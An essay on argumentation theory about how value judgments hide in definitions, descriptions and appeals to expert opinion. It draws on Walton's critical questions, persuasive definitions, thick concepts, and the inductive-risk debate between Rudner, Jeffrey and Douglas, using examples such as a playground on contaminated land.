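One of their examples is Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made it hard for him to walk long distances. In 1997 he asked to use a golf cart in tournaments. The PGA Tour, which runs them, refused because it considered walking an integral part of the game. The US Supreme Court ruled for Martin in 2001. Justice Stevens wrote that the essence of golf had always been making shots. Justice Scalia thought that the sport's ruling body should decide what golf is.

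More facts about Martin's legs would not have settled the judges' disagreement. Stevens's definition helped disabled players to compete, while Scalia's approach left control with the organizers. This difference makes the question of what golf "really is" look more like a choice between inclusion and the independence of sporting bodies. But a definition can serve somebody's interests and still be the better one, so identifying whose interests it serves shows what is at stake without settling which definition is better.

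### Is Assad a force for stability?

Macagno and Walton use a three-level model in which arguments for an action rest on evaluations, and evaluations rest on classifications. They applied it to a *New York Times* editorial of 28 September 2015 about the war in Syria. Vladimir Putin wanted other countries to cooperate with Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, against the Islamic State. Barack Obama wanted a managed transition from Assad to a more inclusive government.

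The table gives a slightly shortened version of their reconstruction, starting from the deepest level.

| Level | Putin | Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assad keeps terrorists and the opposition under control, which prevents change. Stability is resistance to change. So Assad is a force for stability. | Assad met peaceful protests with repression and killing, which created the conditions for the war. So he contributed to instability and terrorism. |
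| Evaluation | Stability is desirable, more so than protecting human rights. So cooperating with Assad is desirable. | Injustice and instability are bad. Justice and permanent stability are more desirable than keeping terrorism under control. So supporting Assad is undesirable. |
| Choice of action | Our aim is to fight terrorism, and cooperating with Assad would help. So we should cooperate with him. | We can fight terrorism by supporting Assad or by removing him, and a transition is the better way. So we should manage a transition. |

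"Assad is a force for stability" sounds like a report on the state of the country, but it supports cooperation with him only with three further premises.

One example is the definition of stability. Macagno and Walton distinguish resistance to change, as when a government puts down an uprising, from an absence of change, as in a country with no uprising. In 2015, Syria could be called stable only in the first sense.

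Another value judgment is that stability is good. Hardly anyone would dispute this in the abstract, but most people who approve of stability are presumably thinking of a country at peace. They may not approve of resistance to change, since whether that is good depends on the change. The argument therefore appeals to people because they take "stability" to mean peace, even though it is defined there as resistance to change.

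The remaining premise ranks stability above human rights. Macagno and Walton are inconsistent about whether Putin's argument needs it. They include it in brackets in their diagram, but write in the text that his argument doesn't need a ranking, because Putin judges Assad only by how much he helps control terrorism. Both can be right, depending on what the listener knows. Someone who has never heard of the repression has nothing to weigh against stability. Once an opponent mentions the repression, a supporter must deny it, show that it doesn't bear on the decision, or claim that stability matters more. A judge who wants to expose the ranking should therefore begin with what the description left out.

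Obama challenges the classification in his reply. According to Macagno and Walton, he qualifies Putin's claim without refuting it, granting that Assad may be able to control terrorism for a time but denying that he is a force for permanent stability. Part of this disagreement is factual, since historians can investigate whether the repression of 2011 made the rise of the Islamic State possible. But two people could agree on that history and still disagree about cooperating with Assad if one cares mainly about the next year and the other about the next twenty years.

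The example also shows how much such an analysis depends on the analyst. "A force for stability" is the editorial's paraphrase of Putin, not a quotation, so the definition that Macagno and Walton examine may not be his. The editorial does quote his claim that Syrian forces were "valiantly fighting terrorism". Macagno and Walton copy this into their diagram but examine neither "valiantly" nor "terrorism", even though the editorial itself objects that Assad's main target had always been his domestic opposition. Whether to classify that opposition as terrorists is at least as important as how to define stability. Macagno and Walton could have raised this question within their three levels, but using the levels did not lead them to it.

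### Persuasive definitions

Defining stability as resistance to change would be what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a persuasive definition. *Persuasive Definitions* (Stevenson, 1938) discusses familiar words that describe something and also carry a strong feeling. A persuasive definition changes what such a word describes, usually by making a vague meaning more precise, but keeps the feeling, so it directs people's approval or disapproval at something new. The speaker may do this without realizing it.

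In his example, two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes few literary references in conversation. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many people with better schooling. By the end, the friend gets credit for being cultured, although no one has learned anything new about him.

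Walton and Macagno give a harsher example, the Leninist definition of peace as whatever favours the spread of Bolshevism, including war. A speaker who accepts this definition can describe the suppression of Bolshevism's opponents as "acts of peace". The speaker never has to claim that suppressing people is good, because the audience doesn't notice that the meaning of "peace" has changed and adds the premise that peace is good.

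ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a French research laboratory's online dictionary of argumentation, gives a good reason for a judge not to hold debaters to the usual meaning of a word. The person who says that the friend lacks culture is also relying on a definition, the traditional one, and using it to influence the other person's opinion. Stevenson attributes a persuasive definition only to the person with the new meaning. A judge who does the same will treat the older value judgment as a fact. If the council has always taken "public safety" to mean the safety of people who live in houses, a critic who includes rough sleepers will seem to be playing with words.

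Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, looks for a way to tell fair redefinitions from unfair ones. Keith Burgess-Jackson had proposed allowing a new definition if it stayed within the word's grey area and a theory supported it. Aberdein objects that a new theory can create the required grey area, so almost any redefinition would pass. He proposes instead that the speaker must make clear which theory the definition comes from and justify the change. In serious argument, this includes explaining why they used the old word instead of inventing a new one.

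Gandhi's definition of victory, on which the defeated side does not hate the victor, meets this standard because listeners can tell that he is proposing a definition and can work out why. A character in an Aldous Huxley novel describes one that doesn't meet it, the brewers' "true temperance", which turns out to mean "a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner".

Aberdein's standard is useful in a debate because a judge can apply it without deciding which definition is right. The judge can ask the debater to define the word, then substitute the definition for the word and see how much of the argument's appeal remains. For example, "Assad is a force for stability, so we should work with him" becomes "Assad prevents change, so we should work with him". Anyone defending the argument then has to explain why preventing change is good in this case.

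### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

Some words carry a judgment even when nobody has redefined them. Philosophers call words like "good" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate something but barely describe it. Applying a thick term, such as "cruel", "kind" or "selfish", involves both an evaluation and a substantial amount of description (Vayrynen, 2016, *Thick Ethical Concepts*). "Safe" often works the same way. An engineer can estimate that a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing this year, but someone who calls the bridge safe is also judging that this chance is low enough.

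Thick terms give rise to a serious objection to the whole idea of finding value premises in descriptions. It can be set out in steps:

1. To find a value premise in a description, a judge must separate what the description reports from what it evaluates.
2. Nobody can do this with thick terms.
3. Avoiding thick terms would not help, because values also guide which facts a speaker selects.
4. So every description of the circumstances involves values.
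5. So it is useless to ask whether a description contains a value judgment, because the answer is always yes.

Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) gives the best-known defence of step 2. A historian can call a ruler cruel simply to report how he ruled, while a parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticizing the teacher. Putnam argues that nobody can split "cruel" into a factual part and an evaluative part. If the factual part were "causes great suffering", surgeons who operated before anaesthetics would have been cruel. "Causes needless suffering" is closer, but "needless" is itself evaluative.

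John McDowell's disentangling argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) lists among the main arguments about thick concepts, supports the same step. Someone who doesn't understand why people condemn cruelty could memorize a list of cruel acts but would not know how to classify a new act.

Other philosophers reply that the two parts may be separable even if no factual description covers exactly the same cases as the word. "Cruel" might mean roughly "bad because of the way it makes someone suffer". On this view, the evaluation is a distinct part of the meaning, but the description leaves open which ways of causing suffering count. The dispute is unresolved, so step 2 is at best uncertain.

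Putnam and McDowell show how hard it is to define "cruel" for every possible case, but a judge may not need such a definition, because a debate is about a particular case. If a debater says that the guards were cruel, the judge can ask what they did. Perhaps they left prisoners without water for two days. Both debaters can check that claim without defining cruelty, and the judge can then consider separately whether to condemn the guards.

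Step 3 comes from Fairclough and Fairclough, who write in a 2012 book quoted by Macagno and Walton that values play a part in the "selection and description of the relevant circumstances". This seems right, but it doesn't turn every selected fact into a value judgment. A doctor measures a patient's blood pressure because she cares about the patient's health, but someone who didn't care would get the same reading. The selection becomes a problem when a missing fact would change the conclusion, as the closure of the night shelter might.

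Even if the first four steps were true, step 5 would not follow. A judge needs to find out whether a description contains a value that somebody could reasonably dispute and that the conclusion depends on. Most descriptions involve some value, but many don't involve one of that kind. Putnam himself accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes. He objected to the claim that every statement must fall on one side or the other.

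### The same measurements, a different verdict

A judge can draw a working distinction between facts and value judgments during a debate by imagining two people with opposed politics who accept every relevant measurement, including counts, records and photographs. If the two would still disagree about a debater's statement, the measurements do not settle it, and the debater needs to give the judge a definition or a value premise.

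The test works well on "full employment", a term Walton and Macagno use to show how the same country can be put in opposite categories. On one definition, a country has full employment when only 5.5% of its people are unemployed. On another, every adult who is able to work must have a full-time job. Suppose a survey finds that 5% are unemployed. Two people who both trust the survey can disagree about the statement "this country has full employment", so the statement fails the test.

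They may only be using the term differently, so this does not yet show that they disagree about values. To find out, the judge can replace the term with the measurement they both accept, that 5% are unemployed. If they then agree about what the government should do, the dispute was only about a word. But if one of them says that the government therefore need not create jobs, the argument depends on the premise that 5% is low enough to accept, given what it would cost to reduce it. The other person can then dispute that premise directly.

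The test fails when the measurement itself depends on a value judgment. Suppose the council drops the word "blighted" and reports that antisocial behaviour in the square rose by 40% last year, and that the police record an incident whenever they find someone asleep on a bench. People who accept the police log will agree on the figure, whatever their politics, so the statement passes as a fact. But the count depends on the judgment that sleeping in public is an offence against other people. The increase may mean only that more people had nowhere to sleep after the shelter closed.

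A judge can apply the test one step earlier and ask whether the same two people, watching the square all night, would count the same incidents. They wouldn't, and their disagreement would expose the value judgment in the police log's percentage. But someone first has to suspect the percentage, which looks much less suspicious than a word like "blighted". Two debaters trained in the same way may both take it for granted.

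## Argument from expert opinion: when experts are cited for value judgments

People rarely question a percentage from a police log, partly because recording incidents is part of police work. They defer even more readily to specialists whose work they could not do themselves. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) describes a halo effect that leads listeners to give an expert's opinion too much credit and can make a layperson who questions it look presumptuous. Walton stresses in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* that what experts say can overwhelm a person's own deliberation about right and wrong, even when the experts disagree.

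Suppose a town council is deciding whether to open a playground on the site of an old gasworks. A councillor argues, "Dr Shah is a toxicologist, and she says we should open the playground, so we should." Dr Shah has tested the soil and knows far more about it than anyone else in the room. But the council also has to decide how much risk to children a playground is worth, and it isn't obvious that she knows more about that.

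### The scheme and its six questions

Walton, in *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining*, gives the scheme for argument from expert opinion in this form:

- Source E is an expert in subject domain S, which contains proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore A is true.

Here E is Dr Shah, S is toxicology and A is "the council should open the playground". Anyone who accepts the first premise accepts that toxicology covers what the council should do. This is easy to miss because the same premise also includes the true claim that Dr Shah is an expert. A 1989 version of the scheme, which Walton also quotes, has a separate premise that A is within the expert's domain. That wording is better for finding hidden value premises because it lets a listener accept Dr Shah's credentials and still reject the claim about her field.

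The scheme has six critical questions:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source?
- Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in?
- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?
- Consistency: is A consistent with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: is E's assertion based on evidence?

All six are useful against a finding, such as "the soil contains benzene". Against a recommendation, several of them let the value premise through.

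If a critic asks about Dr Shah's expertise, the councillor can point to her doctorate and her twenty years of testing contaminated land. An expert's record on findings is informative because later work can show which findings were wrong. Walton reports that the journalist David Freedman concluded in 2010 that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Counting wrong recommendations in the same way would require first deciding which risks had been worth taking.

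The expertise question is more revealing when the speaker hasn't named the expert. Walton calls this omission one of the most common problems with everyday appeals to experts, and it occurs in the earlier argument that "leading economists say that the minimum wage is high enough." If the economists turn out to work for an employers' federation, a listener has some idea of what "enough" means to them.

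The trustworthiness question covers bias, honesty and conscientiousness. It would expose an expert paid by the playground's builder. But an honest expert with no money at stake still has views about how much risk is acceptable. Establishing that Dr Shah is impartial could even help hide her views on this, by making her recommendation look free of values.

Dr Shah can produce the results from sixty soil samples as backup evidence. They support what she says about the soil, but the councillor may present them as support for everything she says. A critic does better to ask which part of her statement the samples support.

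### What did the expert say, and in what field?

The opinion and field questions are more useful here. Suppose Dr Shah's report contains only an estimate that the soil has a 5% probability of harming children who play on it regularly. A critic who asks what she asserted will find that the councillor added the recommendation. To get from the estimate to the recommendation, the councillor needs the hidden value premise that a 5% probability of harm is worth accepting for the sake of a playground.

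Now suppose Dr Shah did write "the council should open the playground". The councillor has quoted her correctly, so asking the opinion question reveals no problem, but asking the field question does. Toxicologists study what substances do to living things, which doesn't teach them how a town should weigh harm to a few children against a place to play for several hundred. The opinion question can therefore expose a value premise added by the person citing the expert, while the field question can expose one added by the expert.

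Neither question mentions values, so a debater can still evade them. The councillor might reply that toxicology is the study of what is safe, so Dr Shah is speaking within her field. This sounds reasonable because "safe", like other thick terms, both describes and evaluates. Longer versions of the list include a sharper sub-question under "field": is expert knowledge in any field directly relevant to deciding this issue? For the playground, the answer is "partly", and the councillor then has to say which part of the decision expert knowledge is relevant to.

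Experts can still reasonably make recommendations. A doctor who tells a patient with pneumonia to take antibiotics relies on the premise that the patient wants to get better, and both of them know it. But if a treatment would add six months of life but cause constant nausea, medical knowledge doesn't settle whether the patient should have it, and the patient is the better source on that. Walton treats expert opinion as a special case of argument from position to know, and his ordinary example is a passer-by who can tell a visitor the way to City Hall. Parents in the town don't need a degree to be in a position to know how much they would mind a 5% risk.

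### How sure must an expert be to say "safe"?

Dr Shah might avoid recommending anything and say only that the site is safe. This sounds like a finding, and it seems to belong to toxicology if any statement does. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives a reason to think that even this statement depends on a value judgment. His argument has these steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
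2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because being wrong could kill people. He also wonders what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before they set off the first atomic bomb.

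Rudner argued that values influence a scientist's decision that the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Values also influence what scientists choose to study, but Rudner accepted that a critic could dismiss those choices as coming before the science itself. The decision about the evidence is harder to dismiss, because without it the scientist has no conclusion.

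A little algebra shows how much depends on this decision. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the site would harm children. Dr Shah can make two mistakes. If she says "safe" and the site is harmful, the cost is H. If she withholds the word and the site is harmless, the town loses a playground for nothing, at a cost of D. Count only the extra cost of being wrong, so that a correct verdict costs nothing. Then:

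- Saying "safe" has an expected cost of pH.
- Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D.

Saying "safe" is the better choice when pH < (1 − p)D. Adding pD to both sides gives p(D + H) < D, and so:

> Say "safe" only if p < D/(D + H).

Suppose Dr Shah's estimate, p, is 0.05. If she thinks harming children would be nine times as bad as losing the playground, then H = 9D and the threshold is 1/10. Her estimate is below it, so she says "safe". If she thinks it would be ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/100 and she says "not safe" on the basis of the same soil samples.

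A judge can also run the calculation backwards. With p at 0.05, the two choices are equally good when H = 19D. So if Dr Shah estimates a 5% risk and calls the site safe, then, assuming she is weighing expected harms, she is treating harm to children as less than nineteen times as bad as the loss of a playground. She may never have considered that comparison, and parents might not expect her verdict to imply it.

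Nobody can measure an injured child in units of playgrounds, so a figure like 9 or 99 is artificial. But the council only needs to know whether the figure is above or below nineteen, and many people could answer that without hesitation.

The threshold also depends on the rule of choosing the option with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this rule with a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should try the ice. Jeffrey contrasts this with Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which minimizes the greatest risk and which Jeffrey considers extremely pessimistic. A council that avoided the worst possible outcome would keep the playground closed whenever H was greater than D, however small p was. Choosing between the rules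 involves a further judgment about how cautious to be.

### Agreement among experts

This matters for the consistency question because experts who agree may share a threshold for acceptable risk as well as the evidence. Suppose three toxicologists estimate the probability of harm at 2%, 5% and 8%, and all call a site safe if the probability is below 10%. Their verdict is unanimous although their estimates differ by a factor of four. A fourth toxicologist with a threshold of 1% would reject the site even at the lowest estimate. A debater who reports that "three independent experts agree that the site is safe" conceals how much their estimates differ and the value judgment they share about acceptable risk.

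The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2000) describes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* how such agreement comes about in research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, researchers give it to some animals and compare them with others that don't get it. Some animals develop cancer even without the chemical, so researchers attribute the extra cancers in the exposed group to it only if the difference between the groups is statistically significant, meaning large enough to pass a set standard.

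A stricter standard produces fewer false positives, where researchers blame a harmless chemical, but more false negatives, where they miss a harmful one. In a given experiment, researchers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

Someone worried about public health has a reason to prefer a looser standard of statistical significance, while someone worried about needless regulation has a reason to prefer a stricter one. But Douglas notes that researchers seldom argue about the standard explicitly and usually take it from the tradition of their field or from their statistical software. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's list of the three levels in common use (5%, 1% and 0.3%) and its remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them. Experts in a field can therefore agree because they all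 inherited the same balance between false positives and false negatives.

The choice of experts can also produce agreement. Walton describes a 2013 study by Haynes and colleagues, who interviewed Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about how they found researchers to consult. The interviewees looked for competence, integrity and "benevolence", which the study describes as commitment to the policy reform agenda. If officials consult only researchers who are committed to a reform, those researchers can be expected to recommend it.

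Courts in the United States have also had trouble deciding how much weight to give agreement among experts. In 1923, a court excluded the results of an early lie detector because the theory behind it had not gained "general acceptance" in its field, and many other courts adopted this standard. Critics objected that ideas can become generally accepted without anyone examining them carefully. In 1993, the Supreme Court made general acceptance only one of several factors, alongside whether a technique is testable and how often it gives wrong results. Experts can measure the error rate, but the judge still has to decide whether it is too high.

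Expert agreement still has value. If four toxicologists with different politics and separate samples all put the probability near 5%, the council has good reason to believe the figure. The consistency question works best when a critic asks separately whether the experts agree about the probability and whether they agree about how low it needs to be.

### Could experts just report the probability?

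In the main reply to Rudner, Jeffrey argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to other people. In his example, tests on a sample from a batch of polio vaccine give some probability to the hypothesis that the batch is free from active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will give the wrong answer to the doctor or to the vet.

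Using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for every decision where less was at stake. According to Jeffrey, the scientist should give both decision-makers the same probability and let each decide, or else make a separate decision for each case. For laws of nature, which people use in countless decisions, he thinks it makes no sense to speak of how serious a mistake would be.

On this view, Dr Shah should report only "5%". The council would then have to set its own threshold in public. This appeals to anyone looking for hidden value premises because it moves the value judgment from the expert to the people who are accountable for it.

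Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this problem was among the most serious for his view, and possibly fatal to it. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

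In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Dr Shah may privately have a degree of belief that she has never decided to accept. But she has to choose some figure or phrase for her report to the council. If she writes "about 5%" when the evidence allows anything from 2% to 12%, a council with a threshold of 10% will think the matter is clearer than it is.

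She could give the whole range instead. But Douglas points out that scientists take inductive risks before they report a result, when they choose a method and classify and interpret the data. Suppose eight of Dr Shah's samples are on the borderline between clean and contaminated. Her estimate falls if she counts them as clean and rises if she counts them as contaminated. The council sees only the estimate, so it can't apply its own values to a choice it doesn't know about. Douglas concludes that scientists have to consider the consequences of getting such choices wrong themselves.

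Dr Shah still may not classify the samples however she likes. Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgment is never evidence for or against a hypothesis, so wanting a playground is not evidence that the soil is clean. Values can only help her decide how much evidence is enough.

Brian MacGillivray has defended the ideal of value-free science for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Regulators face these trade-offs directly. *Practical Values and Uncertainty*, an article on the science behind regulation, argues that better data and methods are not enough to protect health and the environment. Someone also has to decide whether too much regulation would be more acceptable than too little.

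Rudner and Douglas seem right that an expert can't remove every value judgment from a probability. But Jeffrey's advice is still worth following for someone judging a debate. Replacing "safe" with "5%" makes the largest value judgment explicit, and the judge can then ask about the borderline samples. Rudner would probably not have objected, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

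### Are there experts on values?

The field question may not rule out experts on how much risk is acceptable, though it has seemed to so far. Perhaps the councillor cited the wrong expert. If some people know more than others about right and wrong, the council could consult one of them, and the field question would have a good answer even for a value premise.

Peter Singer made a well-known case for moral experts in 1972. He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can spend their working days thinking about moral problems, and that it would be surprising if none of this helped. Another argument starts from how people treat their own judgments. Someone who condemned a friend in anger may reconsider a week later, calmer and better informed, and trust the later verdict. If a person can be better placed to judge on one day than on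 another, it seems possible for one person to be better placed than someone else.

According to *A plea for moral deference*, the most basic objection to relying on others about morality is that moral expertise does not exist. One reason to think so is that moral philosophers disagree widely even when they have the same information. Some critics also doubt that morality is objective enough for anyone to be an expert on it.

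Even if moral experts exist, a layperson may not be able to recognize them. Someone who knows no astronomy can check whether an eclipse arrives when the astronomer predicted it, but no comparable event would show the council which philosopher was right about the playground. Good behaviour isn't a reliable sign either, since a person can be kind and honest without being able to give good advice on a hard case.

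Another worry is that deferring to a moral expert is objectionable even if such experts exist. *A plea for moral deference* notes that other philosophers have called such deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Someone who does the right thing only because an expert recommended it seems to deserve less credit than someone who understands why it is right. This worry matters less for a council, whose main task is to make a good decision rather than to earn moral credit. But a council also owes residents an explanation, and saying that a philosopher recommended the decision is a poor one.

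The modest case for moral expertise is stronger than its critics allow, because years of careful thought about a subject probably improve a person's judgment. But this doesn't save the councillor's argument, since a degree in toxicology is not evidence of moral expertise. Citing a professor of ethics would better satisfy the field question but would raise a problem under the consistency question, because other professors of ethics would disagree.

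The professor could still be very useful to the council. She might point out that the children who would bear the risk have no say in the decision, or that families with gardens need the playground less than families without. The councillors could assess these reasons without having to trust her. Some philosophers similarly argue that governments should take the advice of ethics committees seriously, but not because the members know more than other people about what is moral.

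### Splitting the testimony

A judge can avoid much of this difficulty by dividing what an expert says into a finding, a threshold and a recommendation. The provisional division below combines the six questions with the argument about inductive risk.

| Part | Example | Questions about the expert | Further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | "There is a 5% probability that the soil would harm children." | All six | How uncertain is the estimate, and how did the expert treat borderline data? |
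| Threshold | "That is low enough to call the site safe." | Opinion, field and consistency | How bad would each mistake be, and for whom? |
| Recommendation | "The council should open the playground." | Opinion and field | The critical questions for practical reasoning |

The judge has most reason to defer to the expert on the finding. Whether a critic must back up a doubt about an expert is a separate dispute, but evidence could at least settle a doubt about the finding.

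Asking the opinion question shows whether Dr Shah or the councillor chose the threshold, and asking the field question shows whether either of them has any special authority to choose it. Agreement among experts may show only that the threshold is a convention. Evidence is still relevant to parts of the comparison. Dr Shah can say what illness the soil might cause and how long it would last, which helps the council understand H, but she can't establish by testing soil that H is nine times D.

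Sometimes a law has already set the threshold. If "safe" means only that the benzene is below the legal limit, then Dr Shah is reporting a finding, and whoever set the limit made the value judgment. The judge should still ask what the limit was for, because one designed for car parks would be a bad guide to a place where small children eat soil.

A recommendation involves more than a threshold because the council has more than two options. It could replace the top layer of soil, build the playground somewhere else or spend the money on the swimming pool. The calculation with D and H compared only opening the site with keeping it closed, so the council could accept Dr Shah's threshold and still reject her recommendation. The questions about alternative means, side effects and conflicting goals apply here, and toxicological expertise helps answer only some of them.

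Debaters often quote only an expert's recommendation, so the judge has to work out which findings and value judgments it rests on. If a debater says that leading economists think the minimum wage is high enough, the judge can ask what effects on jobs and pay the economists estimated, and then ask the debater to defend calling the wage "high enough".

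## Who must answer a critical question, and whether the lists are complete

Suppose a judge asks a debater to defend calling the minimum wage "high enough", and the debater moves on to another point. Whether the judge should reject the argument depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to support a claim when someone challenges it. Theorists disagree about who has that burden once a critical question has been asked.

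### Two theories of asking

On Walton's original account, an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and anyone who disagrees has to object. Asking an appropriate critical question is enough to suspend the presumption until the arguer answers. A critic can therefore defeat the council's argument for new benches, at least for the moment, by asking whether there are other ways to keep rough sleepers out of the square, without naming any.

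The philosopher Robert Pinto thought that questions alone could not do this much. He saw them as signposts that show a critic where to look for evidence against an argument. The critic still has to find that evidence, and the argument stands until then.

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, accept part of each account. They distinguish a weak and a strong way of asking the same question. In the weak sense, the critic only wants to know more. The council has to answer, but it can say that it has thought of no other way and invite the critic to suggest one. This answer restores the presumption, and the critic must then show that the answer is inadequate, for example by proposing night patrols. In the strong sense, the critic is implying that a better way exists, and has to support that claim.

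Prakken, Reed and Walton had earlier tried to sort the questions into two kinds. Some challenge an assumption the argument relies on, so the arguer must defend it. Others are closer to accusations, so the asker must back them up. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, tried this test on a longer version of the practical reasoning scheme, but it didn't separate the questions. Each one matched a stated premise, so the arguer would bear the whole burden, even though "are there alternatives?" can also be an accusation.

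### When nobody defends the value

Gordon, Prakken and Walton developed a more exact division in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007). Carneades is a formal model, later also a computer program, named after an ancient Greek sceptic. Whoever sets up a scheme in it sorts the conditions for the argument's success into three kinds:

- Ordinary premise: the arguer must support it unless the other side accepts it, even if nobody asks.
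- Assumption: it holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer must support it.
- Exception: it would defeat the argument, but it counts only if the critic supports it.

In an appeal to an expert, it makes sense to treat "her opinion is based on evidence" as an assumption, since the person citing her should know whether it is. "She has taken a bribe" is sensibly treated as an exception, because otherwise anyone could defeat an expert's testimony just by hinting at a bribe.

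It is less obvious where to put the question "Is this value legitimate?" Suppose the council says that it wants the new benches for the sake of a tidy square. The judge's conclusion depends on how the model classifies the legitimacy of that value:

| Classification | If nobody asks | If someone asks and the council says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise: "Tidiness is a legitimate reason to move people on" | The argument fails unless the council has defended the value or its opponent accepts it | The argument fails |
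| Assumption: the same statement | The argument stands | The argument fails |
| Exception: "Tidiness is not a legitimate reason to move people on" | The argument stands | The argument stands until the critic supports the objection |

Walton's original account gives the same results as the assumption row, and Pinto's gives the same results as the exception row. On Walton's account, if the council stays silent, its argument fails. On Pinto's, silence does not hurt the argument, because the critic has not yet given the council anything to answer. Even when the argument fails, the judge should conclude only that the appeal to tidiness has not supported the benches. The council may have a better argument for them, and its silence does not show that tidiness is a bad reason.

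In Carneades, the person who sets up the scheme chooses the row. Becker's *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* mentions two everyday presumptions that help with this choice. For ethical reasons, courts presume that a defendant is innocent, whether or not innocence is more probable. Choosing a default can therefore be a value judgment. If a judge presumes that the council's value is legitimate, any mistake harms the people who sleep on the benches.

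Becker's other example is a neighbour who accuses you of driving without a licence. The neighbour has the burden of proof, but it is easier for everyone if you show the licence. Similarly, the council chose tidiness and ought to be able to explain why in a few sentences, whereas a critic would have to guess its reasons before arguing against them.

Both examples support making the council answer. The main argument against this is that asking takes much less effort than answering. If the council says that visitors like a tidy square, the critic can ask why it matters what visitors like, and so on until the council runs out of time. Godden and Walton's rule limits this by requiring the critic to show what is wrong with each answer. But the rule also allows the council to give a weak answer, because "yes, people like a tidy square" counts as an answer until somebody shows that it is a poor one.

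Pyon and Ri (2022), in *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, argue that a question like "are there other goals?" is unfair to the arguer, because a critic can prove that there are by giving one example, but the arguer can't prove that there are none by rejecting it. They recommend naming the rival goal and asking whether it is preferable. The critic would then ask the council whether finding rough sleepers a bed would be better than keeping them out of the square. This takes the critic little effort, and the council can't give a relevant answer without comparing the two. A judge could reasonably treat the legitimacy of a value as an assumption and expect the critic to name what it conflicts with.

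Two debaters with the same training may still both find tidiness too obvious to question, and only the first row of the table protects the judge against this. That row has a precedent in law. Godden and Walton point out that a lawyer can't ignore the facts entered into evidence but may ignore the other side's arguments from them, because the jurors are free to draw their own conclusions. A debate judge could similarly accept unchallenged facts but still ask for a defence of an unchallenged value. Doing this for every value would take too long, so it makes sense only for values that the conclusion depends on and that someone could reasonably dispute.

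### Can a list of questions be complete?

A debater can answer every question on a list and still have a bad argument if the list leaves something out. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, Blair (1998) complained that Walton listed critical questions for each scheme without explaining how to tell which questions were right or when a list was complete.

Blair himself answers that the questions concern circumstances that tend to defeat arguments of that kind. In his example, his doctor prescribes ibuprofen for his arthritic knee. The doctor is an expert on such knees, has examined this one, and gives no cause for distrust. Other doctors would prescribe the same drug, and nothing about Blair's health rules it out. If the questions for a sound scheme turn up no such circumstance, Blair writes, there is "simply no reason whatever" to deny the conclusion. This follows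 only if the list covers every circumstance that matters. A patient who would rather put up with a sore knee than take another pill has a reason to refuse, and none of these checks would reveal it.

In another of Blair's examples, the scheme itself contains a value. A driver tells a police officer that it would be wrong to give her a speeding ticket, because the officer let faster drivers go. Blair explains that this kind of argument from analogy presupposes the norm of fairness, that people ought to treat similar cases similarly. The officer replies that she is the one he caught. Blair comments that fairness is neither the only value nor always the highest. A critic who asked only whether the other drivers' cases were similar would still take fairness for granted.

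Godden and Walton reply to Blair by connecting the critical questions to the general standard that a good argument's premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Each question tests one of these requirements at a point where arguments of the given kind commonly fail. If one of the questions cannot be answered, the argument has a problem, but it may still fail in an uncommon way even if all of them are answered. Godden and Walton therefore think the evaluation should stay open until the dialogue ends.

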